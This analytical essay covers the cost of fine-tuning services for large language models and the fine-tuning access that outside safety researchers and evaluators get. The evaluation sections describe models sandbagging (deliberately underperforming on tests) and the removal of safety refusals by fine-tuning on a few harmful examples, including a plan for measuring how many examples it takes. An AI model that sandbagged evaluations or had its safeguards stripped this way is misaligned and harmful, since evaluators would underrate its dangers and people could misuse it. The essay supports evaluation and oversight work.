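The increase raised the cost of reinforcement learning the most, because it involves so much sampling. On Kimi K2.6, generating and then training on the 320 million tokens estimated earlier for Thinking Machines' mathematics experiment would have cost about $2,580 before the increase and $3,310 after it, 28% more. The price of a supervised job with 10 million tokens rose from $44 to $48. These totals exclude the smaller charge for reading prompts.

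Storing an adapter costs very little. Tinker charges $0.10 per gigabyte per month, so a 10-gigabyte adapter costs $1 a month, while a one-terabyte merged checkpoint would cost $100.

Thinking Machines has since built its own large model, Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active, making it almost exactly the size of the example model. But Park argues in *The $2B question* that the company is betting more on customization than on its model's raw power. If so, Thinking Machines has a stronger reason than OpenAI to keep investing in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is central to what it sells.

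### How closely prices follow costs

Tinker's prices for Kimi K2.6 provide a check on the earlier cost estimates. If the model is the same size as Kimi K2, with 32 billion active weights, the computation for LoRA training costs about $0.48 per million tokens on well-used H200s at $5.40 an hour. Tinker charges $4.84, about ten times as much. For generating text, it charges $5.49 per million tokens, about eleven times the $0.50 it would cost on the same GPUs in LMSYS's large shared deployment of Kimi K2.

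The gap has to cover idle machines, failed jobs, small batches, staff and any profit. Thinking Machines is willing to sell tuned versions of a trillion-weight model for a few dollars per million tokens, while a light user's tokens on a private replica would cost over $1,000 per million. The company could be selling below cost to win customers, so its prices don't prove that the service pays for itself.

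Prices for individual models are less informative. Huynh says Tinker prices mixture-of-experts models by their active weights, and the Qwen3.6 models roughly fit this. The 35-billion-weight mixture of experts has only 3 billion active weights and costs much less to train than the dense 27-billion-weight model. But Qwen3.5-397B, with 17 billion active weights, costs more than Kimi K2.6, which has more active weights. Qwen3.5-9B also costs over three times as much to train as Qwen3-8B, though they are nearly the same size. Tinker's prices evidently also reflect factors other than the amount of computation, such as demand or how efficiently its software runs each model.

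Customers can often train small models more cheaply by renting a GPU. Huynh estimates that an A100 rented at $1.30 an hour can train an 8-billion-weight model on 14 million tokens an hour, or about $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.44 on Tinker. He says renting is cheaper if the GPU is busy more than 40–50% of the time, though his own figures imply a break-even point of around 21%. The difference could reflect the work of setting up and running the training software, which Tinker does for its customers. That work is much harder for a model that needs two or more connected machines.

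### One customer's monthly bill

A provider can charge the base model's price for a tuned model's tokens, add a premium, or rent out dedicated GPUs by the hour. The provider pays for idle hardware when it charges per token, but a customer who rents GPUs pays for every hour, even when no one sends a request.

The table compares the three for the example model, using Tinker's sampling price for Kimi K2.6 as the base rate and counting only output tokens. The premium, which is an assumption, doubles the price. A provider would need to charge that much if mixing adapters in a batch halved the speed of its GPUs, and measurements by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues on a much smaller model suggest this could happen.

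| Way of charging | 1 million tokens a day | 300 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, $5.49 per million | $165 | $49,410 |
| Double the base rate | $329 | $98,820 |
| Private eight-GPU replica | $31,104 | $31,104 |

For the light user, even double the base rate costs about a hundredth as much as a private replica. The heavy user would save about $18,000 a month by renting a private replica, if one could handle the traffic. At a fifth of the upper-limit speed, however, a full replica produces only about 240 million tokens a day. The heavy user would then need two, for $62,208 a month, and the base rate would be cheaper.

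Renting becomes cheaper than the base rate at about 190 million tokens a day, and cheaper than the doubled price at about 95 million. Few customers come near either figure. Those who do can also merge their adapter to avoid any loss of speed. Huynh gives similar advice to customers of Tinker, whose sampling price he considers suitable for evaluation but too high for production traffic.

### Why the strongest closed models are rarely tunable

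The cost of serving tuned models was the main objection in 2024, but it explains little of what OpenAI has done. OpenAI is ending new training first and has let customers keep using their existing models, including ones that get hardly any requests. It couldn't have kept private replicas running for all of the hundreds of thousands of models customers had trained by April 2024. It must therefore have found a cheaper way to serve them, by sharing base models, loading copies on demand or deleting unused models. OpenAI retires tuned models together with their base models, which fits sharing best, because a full copy could run without the original. But it might also retire full copies at that point to avoid maintaining old software.

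Sharing a base model becomes expensive again when other customers leave. While the model is popular, revenue from its ordinary traffic covers the GPUs, and the adapters add little to the cost. Once most customers have moved to a newer model, those with adapters may be the only ones left to cover the whole cost. That cost is at least $31,104 a month for the example model, or almost $500,000 a month for an efficient 128-GPU deployment. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity for retired models transfers it to the customers who still want them.

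Models also change so often that maintaining a fine-tuning service means repeating much of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5. By mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 Sol. To offer fine-tuning on each of these as it became current, OpenAI would have had to adapt its training and serving code and repeat its safety tests for three models in under four months. Customers would have had to retrain each time they switched to a newer model. Customers who stay on an old model can't keep using it for long either. GPT-4.1 will have been available for 21 months when it shuts down, and Anthropic has set a tentative retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 14 months after its version date.

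The fewer customers want fine-tuning, the harder it is to justify the work of offering it for each new model. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with good prompts and tools. Laurie Voss, of the AI monitoring company Arize, says that a few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, but they have their own specialists and GPU clusters. According to Voss, most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead.

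Some customers never needed to tune the strongest closed models, because small ones were enough. Asplund reports in *Kyle Corbitt, CEO of OpenPipe, on the future of fine-tuning LLMs* that companies including Notion and Ramp trained small open models on the answers of frontier models such as GPT-4 and cut their costs on repetitive tasks by 90%. Cheaper base models have since weakened the case for tuning small models too. An untuned GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens, slightly less than the $0.60 that Tinker charges for a tuned Qwen3-8B. Price is therefore no longer a reason to tune a small model for any job that Luna can do well untuned.

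Computing capacity was scarce in 2026. AWS raised the price of some important GPU reservations by about 20% from 1 July, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already run short at least once. *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (OpenAI, 2025) records that high load delayed jobs in September 2025, and that OpenAI added capacity and normal service returned after almost 22 hours. But scarcity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the service, because training an adapter takes few GPUs and a provider that is short of them can raise its prices instead, as Thinking Machines did.

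A decision to concentrate on fewer products explains more. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app. Malay Mail's *End of side quest* (2026), an AFP report, says that the company's costs were rising far faster than its revenue and that its applications chief, Fidji Simo, had told staff not to be distracted by "side quests". In June, a month after the fine-tuning announcement, OpenAI also announced that it would end Agent Builder, its reusable prompts and its platform for testing models. Reusable prompts are essentially stored text, so ending them would free very few GPUs, but it would free engineers for other work. Fine-tuning needs both engineers and GPUs, so it would be an obvious product to close if few customers used it.

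Little evidence suggests that OpenAI closed the service to protect its weights. If it had discovered a serious leak, it probably would not have let existing customers keep training for eight months. Managed fine-tuning also exposes less than a low-level training API or a download. Security better explains the limits on what closed providers sell, since Tinker can offer downloads and custom loss functions partly because its base models are already public.

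Concern about misuse could explain why the GPT-5 family never appeared on the public list. Even the best auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested missed many attacks, so OpenAI may have judged that it couldn't check outsiders' fine-tuning jobs well enough to offer its strongest models. But weak demand or the cost of supporting each new model could also explain the decision. The short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons, but the company didn't cite any, and those models were already far weaker than the ones it sold without fine-tuning.

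## Fine-tuning access for outside researchers and evaluators

Safety researchers and evaluators often most need the models that OpenAI and other companies keep out of their fine-tuning services. Evaluators have to test the newest model, and researchers who study abilities found only in the strongest models may learn little from one that is a year or two old. Both groups therefore depend on special arrangements with the companies.

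### What fine-tuning shows that prompting cannot

A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, lacked practice or been sandbagging (deliberately performing worse than it could). Evaluators often can't tell these apart by prompting, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the result depends on which ones they choose.

A company can remove refusals without giving anyone fine-tuning access by lending evaluators a "helpful-only" version of its model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. This version can still sandbag (deliberately underperform) or do badly at an unfamiliar task. Fine-tuning on a few hundred correct solutions can help with both problems, because it gives the model practice and makes good answers more likely even if the model was sandbagging. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026),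 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because fine-tuning can also teach new ones. One check is to train a weaker model on the same data. If it improves as much, the skill probably came from the data. For some purposes the difference hardly matters, since a dangerous ability that anyone could add with a small dataset is also worth knowing about.

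Evaluators can also use fine-tuning to measure how easy it is to remove a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's with only ten examples. An evaluator could train adapters for a new model on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples and record how many it takes before the model stops refusing. Three one-hour LoRA jobs on the example model would cost about $260. A helpful-only version shows what the model does without safety training, but not how much work it takes to undo that training.

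Fine-tuning tests matter most when other people could do the same training. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access to any model that users can fine-tune. This reason will apply less to OpenAI once it stops accepting self-serve fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. But someone who stole the weights could still fine-tune them, so the tests remain relevant to a company worried about theft.

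### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find the least access that would let outsiders do useful safety research. They started with safety papers that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood Research and another company, Conjecture, had published since 2020, and added papers that cited them. After filtering for relevance they had 66. For each one, they recorded which models the researchers had studied and how they had got access to them:

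| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Openly available model | Several of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unusual inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager suggest that the need for fine-tuning may explain why none of the alignment researchers worked through an API. Evaluators used APIs more because much of their work required only prompts and answers.

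The sample overstates how often researchers can use a company's internal models, because the search began with papers from AI companies, and private firms produced 37 of the 66 papers. It also misses projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access. Bucknall and Trager therefore interviewed 12 researchers with different specialties, employers and levels of seniority. Seven of them, all mainly academics, said that a lack of suitable access could decide whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and said the project would be impossible without a practical way to fine-tune one. The largest open models could not substitute because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated.

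Tinker has since removed much of that obstacle for open models, which is enough for research on fine-tuning in general. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular closed model has a hidden ability, or how robust its developer's safety training is.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" that offers at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible methods for trusted researchers who can show they need them. The company would also explain its training algorithm so researchers could compare results across models. They think this explanation would reveal little about the base model. They left out inspection of the model's internals because it is sensitive and the research methods that use it were immature.

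They also want companies to keep old models available so that others can repeat experiments. Commercial services do this badly. After OpenAI retires GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun an experiment on a fine-tuned version of it through OpenAI's ordinary API. A company could keep a retired model running just for researchers, but researchers would probably use it too little to pay for the GPUs. Loading the model for a few scheduled days each month would be cheaper.

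### Three levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things to an evaluator and a company. Charnock and colleagues tried to fix this in January 2026 with a taxonomy based on published evaluation reports, existing standards, earlier research and discussions with experts. It separates access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed for the evaluation, and combines them into three levels. Each level includes the access from the one before:

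| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions, safety filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, responses from the safety filters | Detailed evaluation methods, settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
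| AL3 | Gradients and internal states, fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 might suit models that are a very large advance or whose release depends on the evaluation.

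More of one kind of access usually can't make up for too little of another. Fine-tuning permission is much less useful to an evaluator who has only a week, which is about what outside evaluators got for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The training takes an hour, but the evaluator also has to write the training examples, find a suitable learning rate and check that a poor result isn't due to failed training. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. But some kinds of access save time. With token probabilities, for example, an evaluator can get a precise estimate from fewer answers.

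Deeper access creates risks beyond the theft of weights. An evaluator who removes a model's safeguards produces training data and methods that could help an attacker if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could use the altered model for a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally pass on technical knowledge.

For AL2, Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the weights behind an API, requiring confidentiality agreements, using protected hardware and dividing duties so that no one person controls everything. They also recommend measures that auditors use in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator does. For AL3, the company could use a more powerful API or have evaluators work on its premises. Because these safeguards take staff time to set up, Charnock and colleagues also suggest a single contact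 person for each evaluation and standard terms that reduce negotiation.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. OpenAI's experience supports this for fine-tuning, because the company sold it to thousands of organisations, most of which it presumably knew less well than it knows METR. But that service covered older models and provides little evidence about whether a company can have fine-tuning ready before a release. The case for AL3 is more speculative because, according to the taxonomy, no outside evaluator had tried that level of model access on a closed model by January 2026.

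### Security experts' view of the risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the same problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and staff from frontier companies. The workshops and separate consultations involved 39 experts in total. Google supported the project, and Hurel and colleagues say that Google's views may differ from theirs.

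The main result is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to eight security problems, including theft of the model, stolen login details and harmful use. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. Permission to change the model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, ranks as the riskiest type. It rates high for four problems: tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm, and access that continues after it should have ended. Prompting rates high only for bypassing safeguards.

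The matrix probably exaggerates the danger of training an adapter, because it puts fine-tuning in the same category as direct editing of the weights. Hurel and colleagues define tampering as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model. An evaluator's adapter doesn't change the base weights and affects only requests that specify it. The rating for lingering access fits adapters better. If an evaluator makes an adapter that removes refusals and nobody deletes it afterwards, anyone who steals the evaluator's login gets a ready-made dangerous model.

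The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. The matrix is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how likely an attack is.

The recommended controls include fine-tuning in an isolated environment, login details that expire automatically, logs of each session and background checks on evaluators. Hurel and colleagues would make developers responsible for all the technical controls and have developers and evaluators share most of the rest. Evaluators would have to train their staff in security, store the model's answers safely and pass a security assessment before getting access. An established organisation can probably meet these requirements, but a professor with two students might not be able to without help from a university or funder.

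### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving independent evaluators "appropriate" access to models that pose systemic risks. Charnock and colleagues say this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and they match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

Under Appendix 3.4, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and companies must give evaluation teams the system prompt, training data and earlier test results where the risk and method call for them. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether safeguards withstand deliberate attack, and Charnock and colleagues think evaluators may need fine-tuning for this. Appendix 3.2 is meant to keep tests from underestimating a model, and Charnock and colleagues say companies may offer custom loss functions for that purpose.

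As Charnock and colleagues read the Code, the minimum level of access doesn't include fine-tuning. A company could therefore claim to follow best practice if it gave evaluators a helpful-only version of the model for 20 days and let them switch off the filters. An evaluator could reply that testing safeguards properly under attack requires trying to train them away. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code is open to interpretation and warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

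Their case for calling fine-tuning the state of the art is also fragile, because it rests on what companies have offered before. Their example of supervised fine-tuning comes from OpenAI in 2023. If companies offer less fine-tuning in future, they could argue that the state of the art has changed. A requirement based on what an evaluator needs to find out would be harder to weaken.

### What companies have granted

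OpenAI provided the clearest early example of outside fine-tuning access. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from about 2024, records that OpenAI let academic researchers, including Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang, fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI later opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to customers. The same list shows no outside fine-tuning of frontier models at Google DeepMind, and only one researcher with that access at Anthropic.

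Some later grants of access concerned safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes that test AI models several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses. According to a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, METR said in 2026 that OpenAI had let it test GPT-5.6 Sol "railfree" (without the usual safeguards) before release. Another commenter wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no such access to Anthropic's Claude Fable for AI research tasks. Neither statement mentions fine-tuning, and a company can remove a model's safeguards for an evaluator without letting the evaluator train it.

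The public record may be incomplete. In the same discussion, a commenter who develops evaluation methods at METR said that what METR can disclose depends on its agreement with each company. Another participant suggested that evaluators might keep special access quiet to avoid attracting hackers or prompting other groups to ask the company for the same thing. Others strongly disagreed, arguing that evaluators should be free to complain when they lack access. Secrecy makes it harder for a small research group to know what it can reasonably ask for.

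Outside researchers may now need the government's permission as well as the company's. One commenter recalled that OpenAI once gave the GPT-4 base model, a version without the later training that makes it a useful assistant, to almost any researcher who asked. Another replied that the government might now have to approve access to an unreleased model.

### The dispute over wider access

Stein-Perlman, who started the 2024 exchange about costs, argues in *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* that companies can share more without losing control. He accepts that they should restrict any access that would effectively leak the weights, but thinks they can give a moderate number of researchers limited access, including fine-tuning, and still keep the model secure. He thinks companies are reluctant partly because they fear headlines about researchers making their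 models do frightening things. He doubts the suggestion that they hold back access so that safety researchers will want to work for them.

Supporters of "model access parity" want outsiders who work on safety to have roughly the same models as a company's employees. *Model access for third-parties* estimates that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The post argues that if progress accelerates, even a fixed delay will put outsiders further behind. It estimates that the advantage could grow from 2 to 60 times, but that figure depends on a forecast of AI progress and is much less certain than the point that delays matter more when progress is fast.

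The post gives fine-tuning low priority. It suggests that outsiders who need a model to be better at something write tasks and ask the company to train on them. The company then wouldn't have to build an API, and this could work well for a group that wants a better assistant. It wouldn't suit an evaluator, who would have to trust the company to train the model properly and would reveal the test in advance.

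Companies have real reasons for caution. Anthropic complained about the staff time involved, and Hurel and colleagues report that companies also worry about leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering.

The security objection is weaker for a small programme than for a public service, because a company can vet each researcher and restrict what the API allows. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects companies to want secure training APIs for their own employees anyway, and Redwood Research recommends something similar. Once such an API exists, giving outsiders access costs less. Until then, a company may have to build one mainly for outsiders, which makes the objection about staff time harder to dismiss.

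### What twenty research groups would cost

Suppose a company gives 20 groups access to the example model for a month, and each group trains ten versions. With LoRA, the groups can share one eight-GPU replica that runs all month. If each adapter takes up 1 gigabyte and each group loads one adapter at a time, the replica still has room for about 300 conversations at once. With full fine-tuning, each group gets its own replica.

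Many researchers deliberately train models to misbehave, and those models would fail the automatic checks that providers use for ordinary customers. The estimate therefore assumes that a person spends two hours reviewing each version, at $100 an hour.

| Monthly cost for 20 groups | Adapters on one replica | Twenty dedicated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the models running | $31,104 | $622,080 |
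| Training 200 versions | $17,280 | $129,600 |
| Reviewing 200 versions | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $88,384 | $791,680 |

Adapters cost about $4,400 per group, and dedicated copies cost about $39,600. Staff account for nearly half the cost of the adapter programme, so cheaper GPUs would help less than simpler reviews. If each adapter were 8 gigabytes, the groups would need a second replica, raising the total to about $119,000.

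Loading the dedicated copies on demand would make them much cheaper. If each ran for two hours on each of 22 working days, and the company could use the GPUs for other work the rest of the time, all 20 would cost about $40,000 a month. The total would fall to about $210,000, a little over twice the cost of adapters. The company could then afford to offer full fine-tuning for the few projects that need it.

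These calculations support Stein-Perlman's side on computing costs. A programme with adapters would cost about $1.1 million a year, not counting the engineers who build the service and adapt it to each new model. Four engineers working full time at the same $100 an hour would add about $800,000 a year, and the engineers might be harder to spare than the money.

### Remote access, visits and sending code

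Remote access through an API is the most convenient arrangement for researchers because they can train an adapter, test it and train a better one in the same day. The main weakness is that a stolen login may work from anywhere.

Working on the company's premises makes more sense when an evaluator needs gradients, internal states or confidential documents. The company can provide the computer, block outside connections and have an employee stay with visitors. If each of the 20 groups spent five days there with its own escort, the escorts' time would cost about $80,000, almost as much as the whole remote programme. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 might avoid some of this cost by staying longer and learning the company's systems, though being embedded doesn't by itself give them permission to fine-tune.

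Stein-Perlman also mentions a more speculative option, in which researchers who study a model's internals would send their code to the company to run and receive the results. Bucknall and Trager describe a similar proposal from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. Auditors would write and test their code on a mock version of the system before the company ran it on the real one. The same approach could work for fine-tuning, with the company returning only test scores.

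To protect the weights, someone has to check the evaluator's code and limit the output sent back, which slows research. If each round takes two working days, an evaluator gets ten attempts in the Code's 20 business days and two or three in a single week. That may be enough to repeat a test that already works on an open model, but it is a poor way to develop a new test.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. With any of these arrangements, the questions may pass through the company's machines, and a company that kept them could train its next model to do well on the test. Contracts can forbid this, and protected hardware could hide the questions from the company and the weights from the evaluator, but Charnock and colleagues say these hardware tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate. For now, a company could offer most groups remote fine-tuning with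 a few fixed loss functions, and reserve visits and code reviews for work that needs deeper access.
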